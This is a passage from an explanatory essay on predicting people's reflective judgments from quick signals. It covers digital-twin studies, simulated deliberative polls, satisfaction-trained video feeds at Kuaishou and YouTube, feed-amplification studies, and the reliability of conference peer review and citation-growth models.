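Two members of the team tried predicting the slow answers by hand. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), they found this very difficult and did about as well as simple models. Ought took this as some evidence that the algorithms weren't missing patterns in the data that were obvious to people. The project had used about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time alone "for relatively little scientific gain". Ought still considered the problem important, but put the project on hold until it could use data from its own work on breaking difficult questions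 into small pieces. It worried that lessons from Fermi questions and fact-checks might not carry over to the setting it cared about.

A third task might have avoided some of these problems. Evans and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how useful a paper was for their own research, rather than whether a conference should accept it. The answers should differ between people for good reasons, since one researcher may like detailed proofs and another may prefer explanations in words. In return, Ought offered participants recommendations of papers they might like. Too few volunteers took part, and the group published no results. They still thought some version of the task was worth trying again.

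### Predicting particular people with language models

Language models have largely removed the third obstacle. A current model has been trained on a great deal of text about blue whales and American politics, probably including many of PolitiFact's verdicts. But the second clairvoyant row suggests a limit to how much this would help. A model given only every verdict and people's average answers would have an error of 0.112 on the fact-checks. To do better, it would also need information about which people make which mistakes.

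Later studies address this by collecting hours of information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an automated interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The main test was 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, which measured how consistent their answers were.

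The original version of the study reports that the model chose the person's answer 69% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second for each person gives an average of 0.85. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added further comparisons:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
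|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a smaller model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer would give a normalised score of about 0.75, so a score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. A fairer comparison starts from that baseline's raw accuracy, 59.3%. The interview closes half of the gap between 59.3% and the person's own consistency, 79.5%, and the fine-tuned model closes nearly four fifths. This substantial improvement depends on knowing the individual, since demographic details add only about one percentage point. A perfect model could score above 79.5%, because it would be free of people's slips.

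Randomly removing 80% of each interview transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interview contains explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, and gives the model some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten.

The same information did not help predict choices in economic games, in which participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own repeated choices differed by 0.21. The model's predictions overstated how self-interested and calculating people would be. Several of the researchers have since founded companies that develop simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before then.

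Another group found much weaker results with a similar amount of information. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for about two and a half hours each on personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and many other topics. A *digital twin* is a model that receives one person's answers and imitates that person. They measured accuracy as one minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale, so predicting 6 on a seven-point scale when the person said 5 scores 0.83. By this measure, people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.82, and the twins reached 0.72 on questions they had not seen.

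In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The twins' accuracy was 0.748. Models given only a person's demographic details scored 0.746, not a statistically significant difference. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. High accuracy on this scale is therefore weak evidence that a twin captures how its person differs from other people.

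Correlation is more revealing, provided it is measured across people on a single question. Across a list of questions, a twin that gives only typical answers, such as liking holidays and disliking queues, will correlate well with nearly everybody. Peng and colleagues therefore checked, for each question, whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic details alone. By the rule of thumb for combining predictions with slow labels, a correlation of 0.20 would reduce the number of labels needed by about 4%. The twins estimated the average answer to a question roughly as accurately as a sample of ten real people.

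The two sets of results probably differ largely because of how closely the known answers resemble the ones to be predicted. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from an interview about people's lives and opinions, while Peng and colleagues tried to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations from personality tests and reasoning puzzles. The two versions of the interview study support this explanation. In 2024, the researchers hid a participant's answers to all questions in the same category as the one they were predicting, and models that used surveys did clearly worse than models that used interviews. In the revision, they hid only the questions being predicted, and the two did equally well. The revision's newer model may also have contributed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

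Participants in the interview study received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds twins more cheaply from existing socio-economic survey data, which covers topics such as employment, family and how people spend their time. However, the builder is limited to the questions in the original survey.

These studies have made progress on the second and third problems of the 2018 dataset, but almost none on the first. Participants in both projects spent roughly 15 seconds on each survey question, about as long as the fast window for a Fermi question. Repeating a questionnaire two weeks later measures how stable people's quick answers are, and a twin that matched those answers perfectly might still fail to predict what the person would conclude after studying the issue.

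### Predicting opinions after deliberation

Deliberative polls collect people's answers before and after days of study, so they can supply slow labels. *DeliberationBench* (2026) also proposes them as a standard for judging how language models influence people's views, on the grounds that many people regard the polls' effect on opinions as beneficial.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce a poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They sampled 498 people's records from the first survey and gave six language models each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The researchers compared the share who wanted to resume construction,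 leaving out anyone who chose neither side:

| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After studying the arguments | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

Five of the six models were already significantly wrong at the start. Reading the arguments slightly raised support in the real panel but lowered it in five of the models, by up to 28 percentage points. After the debates, all six had a majority against the reactors. A prediction of no change in the panel's views would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the best model missed it by ten. In the Texas electricity polls, a prediction of no change would have been wrong by 32 points. But it takes no further work once the first survey exists, so a predictor of considered opinion should at least do better.

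The simulated discussions also seem to have had little influence on whether agents changed their minds. When Jang and colleagues let each agent see only its own contributions, the final results differed from those of the debates by at most nine points. They then gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. Fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source, but between 81% and 93% changed when the prompt presented it as something they had just said. Using a fictional name for the power plant didn't bring the results much closer to the real panel's, so the models' knowledge of the actual outcome doesn't explain the errors.

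This test was harder than the interview study in one respect, because each agent had only five facts about its person. When the researchers also gave agents their person's first answer, the final shares came closer to the real ones, mostly because the agents stayed on the side they were given. The real participants also spent three days with experts and moderators, which three rounds of short speeches can't reproduce. A test that combined long interviews with a real deliberation would be more informative.

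Such a test would also need individual answers from after the deliberation. The Korean organisers released individual records only for the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare overall shares but not check whether a model could predict who would change sides. Overall shares can hide many individual changes of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls and finds that participants changed places relative to one another, rather than all moving in the same direction. It also finds that the support people expressed for arguments during the discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when the arguments came with good reasons. But a team can observe this signal only after paying for people to deliberate.

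## Video and news feeds

A video app can at most ask viewers to answer a survey question with a tap, not to deliberate about each clip for three days. So few people respond that the app has to predict nearly all of the answers from behaviour. This is the lecture site's problem on a much larger scale, except that the app predicts a survey answer, which is still only a fast judgment, instead of the historian's verdict.

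### Kuaishou's questionnaire

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system that engineers at Kuaishou built to train a video feed on survey answers. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen while a video plays, but only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. She can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain", or ignore the question. The engineers want to capture her immediate experience, which they distinguish from her long-term interests and her values.

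Because the question interrupts people, the app shows it on about 0.5% of views, and viewers tap on fewer than 2% of those. That gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watched 200 videos a day would answer, on average, less than once every fifty days.

Li and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour. Viewers who tapped "Satisfied" engaged with that video more than they did with videos in general, and those who tapped "Dissatisfied" engaged with it less, so people probably aren't tapping at random. But the answers are worth collecting because they sometimes disagree with behaviour, and an overall correlation does little to show whether to trust them when they do.

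Survey answers are so scarce that the behavioural data can easily outweigh them. The ranking model learns continuously, adjusting its parameters slightly after every batch of views. If watch time and survey answers adjusted the same parameters, about ten thousand views would influence them for every survey answer. The engineers could give each answer ten thousand times the weight, but then a few careless answers could disrupt the whole feed.

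EASQ gives the answers a path of their own. Let x stand for the data on a viewer and a video, and let W be a large grid of numbers that the model multiplies by x. The engineers add a second, much smaller path, BAx, using a technique called low-rank adaptation. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while A and B might contain 16,000 between them. The model then predicts behaviour from

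Wx + stop(BAx)

and survey answers from

stop(Wx) + BAx.

Here "stop" means the model uses the value inside the brackets but doesn't change the numbers that produce it when the prediction is wrong. Errors in predicting behaviour therefore change W but not A or B, and errors in predicting answers do the reverse. A separate group of small networks turns each sum into a score, and the model learns both scores from pairs of videos using the Bradley–Terry formula.

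The feed ranks videos by the behaviour score, so the survey answers still have to influence that score, which they do partly through BAx. The engineers also add a third training objective, adapted from a method for training language models on people's comparisons. When two videos have different survey answers, this objective raises the behaviour score of the more satisfying one relative to the other, using the satisfaction score as a reference point. This objective does adjust W, so its weight matters. Increasing the weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. When the engineers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the small path BAx hurt performance the most.

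On past questionnaire data from two parts of the app, EASQ put a satisfying video first in 47.7% and 51.1% of cases, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best earlier method. The engineers then gave it a randomly chosen 5.1% of the main traffic for seven days and compared the results with the existing feed:

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
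| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Li and colleagues describe the main gains as statistically significant but don't give intervals. They also infer lasting value to users from the extra time in the app, but time can also rise because content becomes harder to stop watching, as in the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues. The changes in the survey answers are better evidence, because they show that training a system on a question can improve the answers to it. Viewers might still judge the same videos differently a day later.

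### Who answers the question

When 98% of people ignore a question, those who answer may differ from the rest. The resulting error is *response bias*. The standard correction, *inverse-propensity weighting*, weights each answer in inverse proportion to how likely that kind of person is to answer.

Suppose that an app asks its question on 10,000 views, half of them by regular users and half by occasional ones. Regular users like the app more and also answer more often:

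| | Views | Satisfied viewers | Answers | "Satisfied" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 5,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 120 |
| Occasional users | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 25 |

The true satisfaction rate is 65% (6,500 of 10,000 views), but the rate among the answers is 72.5% (145 of 200). Regular users answer 3% of the time and occasional users 1%, so each answer from a regular user should count as about 33 views and each answer from an occasional user as 100. Regular users gave 120 of the satisfied answers and occasional users gave 25, so the corrected number of satisfied views is 120/0.03 + 25/0.01 = 6,500, which matches the true count.

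The correction works here because, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to answer. Suppose occasional users answer mostly when a video annoys them, so that only 10 of their 50 answers are "Satisfied". They still answer 1% of the time, so the weights don't change, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 1,000 out of 10,000, or 50%. The uncorrected estimate is 130 out of 200, or 65%, which happens to match the true share. So weighting by what a platform knows about its users can make an estimate worse if users' decision to answer depends on what their answer would be.

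Weighting also reduces precision. The 200 weighted answers in the example are about as informative as 150 unweighted ones. If a group answered only one time in a thousand, each of its answers would represent a thousand views, and one accidental tap would shift the estimate noticeably.

Weighting can't correct for views that the app never asks about. On Kuaishou, a viewer who swipes away from a long video after two seconds never sees the question. The engineers chose the seven-second rule so that people would have seen enough to judge, which is reasonable, but the answers therefore describe only videos that people watched past the first few seconds.

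EASQ's training objectives do not include such weights, although Li and colleagues cite earlier work that used them. A platform could find out how much this matters by paying a random sample of people who ignored the question to answer it. If their answers resembled those of similar people who answered without being paid, the weighting would be adequate.

### The latent-value model at YouTube Shorts

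Survey answers can also be one signal among many. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Google built for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The model treats watch time, likes, dislikes, skips and survey answers as noisy measurements of a latent value, much as the anchor-variable method did for Twitter notifications. The paper uses "value" to mean whatever preference lies behind a viewer's reactions to one video, and explicitly not the video's long-term value to her.

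The model first predicts each reaction from things that have little to do with whether this viewer likes this video, namely the video's length, her general habits and the circumstances of the session. A second part of the model uses all the available information to predict what is left over:

log-odds of a reaction = baseline(length, habits, session) + advantage(latent value).

The baseline is trained separately, so the second part captures only what the baseline misses. Suppose one viewer likes 20% of the videos she sees and has a 40% chance of liking this one, while another likes only 1% and has a 4% chance. Ranking by the probability of a like favours the first viewer's video. But the first viewer's odds of liking the video are 2.7 times her usual odds, and the second viewer's are 4.1 times hers, so the "like" prediction is stronger evidence of value for the second viewer.

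The latent value consists of three numbers. *Consumption* reflects how much of a video someone watches, *active response* reflects how inclined they are to press any button, and *valence* reflects whether their reaction is positive or negative. Suppose three people watch a video to the end, then one scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike". All three have the same consumption, but only the last two responded actively, and those two differ only in valence.

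Without constraints, a model could mix the three numbers in any way, or reverse their signs, and predict equally well. The engineers prevent this by letting watch-time predictions use only consumption, and predictions of explicit feedback use only active response and valence. Dislikes and survey answers determine which end of the valence scale is positive. In each of three models trained from scratch, liked videos and those with negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on valence. The feed ranks by consumption and valence but not active response, because a tendency to press buttons isn't evidence of liking something.

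The model did better than YouTube's existing system on three of the four offline measures:

| Prediction | Existing system | Latent-value model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time (error, lower is better) | 24.47 | 23.35 |
| Likes (higher is better) | 0.252 | 0.319 |
| Dislikes (higher is better) | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| Completion (higher is better) | 0.690 | 0.672 |

The scores in the last three rows measure how well a model picks out the views that led to a given reaction. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of views that led to that reaction. The figures for dislikes are so small because dislikes are rare.

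Predictions got worse for videos under a minute and better for longer ones. Chang and colleagues say the completion score got worse because the old system exploited people's tendency to finish short videos. That can't be the whole explanation, because the new model's completion predictions include the baseline, which also uses length. Reducing everything to three numbers may have lost some information.

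Raw likes largely reflect who tends to press the like button, which is why removing habits is useful. The baseline alone scored 0.186, the latent value alone 0.072, and the two together 0.319.

In a 14-day online test, the model raised YouTube's primary "viewer enjoyment" metric by 2.67% without noticeably changing the other measures that the company monitors to catch harm. Chang and colleagues don't define that metric. The gain is a substantial success if the metric comes from surveys, but it may only mean that people watched differently if the metric comes from behaviour. The four offline measures don't include survey answers either, so there is no direct test of whether the latent value predicts what viewers say when asked.

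*MTRec* (2025) infers satisfaction without any survey answers. Its method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a hidden reward that would explain users' actions, assuming that they act to maximise their total satisfaction over time. If a user clicks on a news story and then avoids the topic, the method can infer that the user disliked the story, even though the click alone would count as a positive signal. The inferred reward then becomes an extra training objective for an ordinary recommender.

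On a video platform with tens of millions of daily users, this raised average viewing time by about 7% over a week. But the baseline was a model trained only to predict clicks, and almost any information about what happens after the click might have raised viewing time. The researchers acknowledge that they had no true satisfaction labels to check the inferred rewards against. A person who keeps watching on impulse also violates the method's central assumption. Her behaviour would look like enjoyment, and the recommender would offer her more of the same.

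### Comparing feeds with what people say they want

These company tests don't measure how far an ordinary engagement-ranked feed differs from what its users say they want. To find out, researchers have to collect what the feed shows people and ask them about it.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions about political tweets.

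The chronological tweets make the comparison fairer because people choose whom to follow, and someone whose feed is full of anger may have followed angry people. Comparing the algorithm's tweets with the chronological ones shows what the algorithm adds to that choice, and asking users about each tweet shows whether they want what it adds.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for retention, but readers reported more of all four emotions measured, including happiness and anger. They also didn't prefer the political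 tweets the algorithm had chosen.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each user from the collected tweets that the user said they valued most. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. Someone who wants people to encounter opposing arguments would therefore object to giving users only what they ask for, and some users might share that objection after reflection.

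The researchers registered the study's outcomes and analyses in advance, but the third timeline was an exploratory addition. That timeline also used people's actual answers about at most a few dozen tweets, while a real platform would have to predict answers for thousands of candidates and would make mistakes. Participants judged each tweet as they worked through a paid survey, so their answers were more deliberate than a click but did not reflect long thought.

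In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked whether algorithms learn more bias from automatic behaviour than from deliberate choices. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose among films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly gave the strangers names suggesting they belonged to the participant's own group or to another. People favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

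The researchers then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts using the reactions people have as they scroll, while People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice people make more deliberately. Participants said how much they wanted to see each post, and the News Feed rankings correlated with their answers. But among posts that people wanted to see equally, those from friends of another race ranked lower. When friends were of the user's own race, their posts in the bottom quarter of preference ranked nearly as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions. The same pattern appeared in India between Hindus and Muslims.

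An algorithm can also spread a bias beyond the people and posts it came from. It predicts clicks on a new post from clicks on similar posts. If some users are reluctant to click on some posts by out-group friends, the algorithm will predict fewer clicks on all posts by out-group friends, even for users who aren't reluctant.

The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiment because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how automatically people behave. People may also have hidden their prejudices when they said which posts they wanted. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that dishonest answers should have produced a gap in the friend suggestions too.

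*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026), a position paper, argues that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than reflective judgments because they are more frequent and more alike across people. A team that keeps whichever signals its model predicts best will therefore tend to keep the impulsive ones, even without intending to. The paper contains no new data, but its argument is a good reason to compare signals by how well they predict slow labels rather than by how easy they are to predict.

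### What a better feed would cost

If users would prefer a different feed, a platform will want to know how much engagement it would lose by providing one. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) estimated this for Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and discuss news articles. He measured engagement by the number of comments and quality by ratings of each publisher's credibility.

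Comments alone can't show which articles people find most interesting, because higher-ranked articles get more comments partly due to their position. To separate the effect of position from that of interest, Moehring used Reddit's published code to recalculate the score that determined each post's position. He then compared posts with almost equal scores, which should be about equally interesting even though one appears above the other. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%. A feed that learns from raw comments would therefore partly learn from its own earlier rankings.

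Lerman describes an experiment called MusicLab, in which participants could download songs by unknown artists from a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. A few songs became very popular, but they differed between runs of the experiment, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success.

Moehring used his estimates to simulate other rankings. A personalised feed that maximised comments would change little for people who already read credible publishers, but it would show readers of less credible publishers even more from those publishers. A feed that maximised engagement with credible publishers would reduce comments by 5.0%. A compromise between the two would reduce comments by 2.0% and raise the credible share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible improvement.

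These figures come from a model of how people decide to comment, so they leave out the many people who read without commenting and any change in habits after the ranking changes. Credibility here is what advertisers and policy makers want from a feed. Readers might want it too if they thought about it, but Moehring didn't ask them.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, use a theoretical model to show that a platform may be able to serve its users much better while giving up almost nothing. In the model, a user visits repeatedly, sees two items each time, and picks the one she values more or does something else. Everybody values popular items at about 1. Niche items might be worth 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to everybody else, so on average they are worth nothing. The platform doesn't know which users value the niche items.

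A platform that counts choices counts them all equally, whether the chosen item is worth 1 or 99 to the user. A user shown two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time, but this falls to 76% if the platform replaces one with a niche item she dislikes. When enthusiasts for niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing those items, so it never finds out who would have loved them.

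The alternative is to begin with one item of each kind. When a user passes over the niche item, the platform switches to two popular ones. For users who dislike niche items, this takes an average of only 1.1 visits, so the platform loses little. The few enthusiasts keep choosing the niche item, and the platform keeps showing it to them. How much the experiment costs depends on how much the platform cares about later visits:

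| Value placed on each next visit, relative to the current one | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 99.9% | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Almost all of the gain in utility comes from large gains for a few people. One user in a hundred gains about 99 per visit, which averages to about 1 across all users, compared with an average of 1.86 from popular items alone. In simulations with other distributions, Besbes and colleagues again found large gains for small losses, but only when a few users accounted for enough of the niche items' value.

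The model also assumes that people always choose what is best for them. The platform serves its users badly because it fails to explore, and it could show a wider variety of items while losing little engagement. In the two-selves model, the platform's most engaging content can be the content people regret, and removing it lowers engagement directly. Besbes and colleagues leave such inconsistent preferences for future work. Their result suggests that more variety could help a user who has never come across the lectures she would love, but it doesn't show how to help one who can't stop watching celebrity gossip.

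### Commercial incentives and Christiano's forecast

Platforms earn more from advertising when people spend longer in the app, so they have reason to adopt satisfaction measures only where these don't reduce that time. In the discussion of his 2016 post, Christiano said he expected the loss of advertising revenue to be small. He thought that concern for public image, and the wishes of owners and engineers, would push companies towards serving users' preferences. He also suggested that in the long run services like Facebook would maximise total welfare and take a share of it. The sceptical reader replied that markets do this only under special conditions, which a monopoly, for example, doesn't meet.

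Satisfaction and watch time rose together at Kuaishou, which seems to favour Christiano. But companies have little reason to deploy or publish a system that pleased viewers and lost watch time, so published successes don't show how often satisfaction and watch time conflict. EASQ also kept behaviour as its main objective and added the survey answers to it, which is the version of the idea least likely to hurt the company's business.

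Retention could align the interests of platforms and users, since people who regret their time in an app may eventually leave. A feed trained on satisfaction might therefore keep even more users than engagement ranking does. EASQ's retention gain of about 0.04% is in the right direction but small. If retention is measured as the number of days on which people open the app, and a typical user opens it five days a week, the gain is one extra day a week for roughly every 480 users. A one-week test also can't detect people who would have left after six months. A platform could measure the long-term effect by giving a small random group of users the satisfaction-trained feed for a year or more and counting how many remained.

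Advertisers also put some pressure on platforms to improve their feeds. Moehring notes that advertisers don't like to appear beside low-quality news, so a platform might gain more from a better feed than it lost in comments. This pressure protects users only from things that advertisers also object to. For example, an advertiser has no obvious reason to object if someone stays up until three in the morning watching harmless cooking videos.

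Christiano forecast that within five years, by about 2021, Google or Facebook would start surveying users in detail and explicitly optimising for the answers. By then, Google researchers had published a method for estimating satisfaction from survey answers while correcting for who responds, which Li and colleagues cite and date to 2020. They also cite a 2022 paper on building predicted satisfaction into a recommender's reward. Companies usually publish after a delay, so the forecast probably came true, or nearly did, if it only required survey answers to be one of the things the system optimised.

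These systems fall short of the forecast if it is taken literally. Viewers answer a single question about the video on the screen rather than a detailed survey, and in 2026 survey answers were still only one of several signals YouTube Shorts used for ranking. Christiano's original proposal was more ambitious than the forecast, because it concerned what users would endorse on reflection. Neither Kuaishou's questionnaire nor the published description of the YouTube model includes a question asked after viewers have had time to reflect.

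## Peer review, citations and replication

Researchers judge one another's papers repeatedly, and the later judgments draw on far more time and evidence than any video platform allows. Evans and colleagues attracted too few volunteers for their own paper-rating task. They suggested predicting a paper's review score and then using that score to predict the paper's influence, and noted that a "test of time" verdict takes a decade. Each judgment below can help predict a slower one.

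| Judgment | When it arrives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the abstract | Minutes | Whether the topic and claims look promising |
| Reviewers' scores | About four months | What a few experts think of the whole paper |
| Early citations | Two to five years | How many researchers have found it worth mentioning so far |
| Long-run citations | Decades | How much later work mentions it |
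| Replication | Years, if ever | Whether the result appears again when others repeat the study |
| Test-of-time award | About ten years | What a committee thinks with hindsight |

Only replication directly tests whether a finding holds up. Awards given years after publication have the benefit of hindsight but are too rare to train a model on. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave its 2024 Test of Time Award to two of the 414 papers it had presented in 2014, and both already had tens of thousands of citations.

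### How far reviewers agree

In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (50.6%), but it would have accepted only 14.9% of the rejected ones. Each committee's area chair, who recommended the decision, could mark it as borderline. Counting disagreements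 over such papers as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. However, the committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

The committees agreed least on which papers to highlight. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A model trained to predict which papers get a talk would therefore be learning something close to noise.

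These figures limit how accurate any predictor of acceptance can appear. If we use the same calculation as for the historian who marked lectures twice, a 23% disagreement rate implies that about 13% of decisions are slips, so even a perfect model would match one committee only about 87% of the time. Predicting rejection for every paper is already right 77% of the time. The ceiling is below 87% if slips mostly affect borderline papers, as they probably do.

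Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into what reviewers of a paper share, how harsh the particular reviewer is, and an opinion peculiar to that reviewer. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, half of the variation in a score came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They compare the resulting correlation of 0.50 with the 0.55 observed between the two committees' average scores. But 0.50 is what their model implies for two single reviewers. For averages of three reviewers it implies

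1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75,

so the committees agreed much less than the model predicts. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, which the model would mistake for shared insight into the paper. In 2021, discussion hardly changed the correlation between committees, which went from 0.575 to 0.586.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to rank their own submissions. Co-authors disagreed about the order of their joint papers about a third of the time, so careless reviewing doesn't explain all of the disagreement among reviewers.

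### Whether scores predict citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not good ones.

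The contrast between rejected and accepted papers is weaker than it looks, because accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if reviewers are equally perceptive throughout. If scores follow a normal distribution and the conference accepts the top quarter, the relationship that produces a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would produce only about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, which is modest evidence that reviewers do somewhat worse at the top. The 2021 experiment supports this conclusion more directly, because committees that can't agree on which papers are best can't both be identifying them correctly.

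Reviewers also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and their answers correlated with citations at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. This by-product of the review predicted citations better than the verdict did, much as response time can add information to a choice. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

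These results don't show that citations are the correct measure of a paper's quality. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The reviewers may have misjudged it, its authors may have improved it afterwards, or its topic may have become fashionable.

### What early citations predict

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a formula for how a paper's citations grow. It combines three mechanisms. Researchers are more likely to find and cite a paper that others have already cited, which network scientists call *preferential attachment*. Papers age, because later work absorbs their ideas. Papers also differ in *fitness*, which stands for how strongly the research community responds to them. After t years, the expected number of citations is

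c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the constant m is 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. For each paper, λ is its relative fitness, μ determines how soon the citations arrive, and σ determines how long they keep coming. Φ approaches 1 over time, so the lifetime total is m(e^λ − 1), or about 52 citations for λ = 1 and 192 for λ = 2. This total doesn't depend on μ or σ, so a paper that is cited slowly at first can end up with as many citations as one that was popular immediately.

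Wang and colleagues fitted the three numbers to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, then predicted a range for each paper's citation count 25 years later. The actual count fell within the range for 93.5% of papers. The ranges extend about two standard deviations each way, so they should contain about 95% of the counts if the model is well calibrated. The result therefore shows that the model's uncertainty estimates were about right, but not that its predictions were precise. The researchers acknowledge that the formula can't predict revivals, such as the burst of citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs four decades after they published it.

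Five years of noisy citation counts are little data for estimating three parameters. In their *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), Wang, Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis and got absurd estimates for 14.75% of papers, including values of λ above 10. At λ = 10, the formula predicts about 660,000 citations. They found that using short-term citations as the forecast worked better than the model. *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) attributes these results to overfitting, which standard regularisation prevents, and maintains that the model beats the simple forecast even without regularisation.

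Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers for fifty years, all with at least ten citations in their first five. They grouped the papers by the shape of their citation histories, fitted several models to the first ten years, and predicted the fiftieth. For the 36% of papers that peaked earliest, no model beat the assumption that they would never be cited again. The formula of Wang and colleagues did best on the rest, but its predictions were off by about 40% on average for a group of 374 papers that had received only 7% of their eventual citations after two years. Sixty percent of this group were among the most cited tenth of the sample, yet after two years the group looked like the others.

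Early citations therefore work best for ordinary papers and worst for the ones a committee would most like to identify. Predicting total citations also makes forecasts look better than they are, because the total includes citations already known when the forecast is made. If a paper has 40 citations after five years and 50 after thirty, a forecast of no further citations is off by only 20%, although it missed all 10 later citations. A stricter test would score only the prediction of new citations.

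### Whether attention tracks soundness

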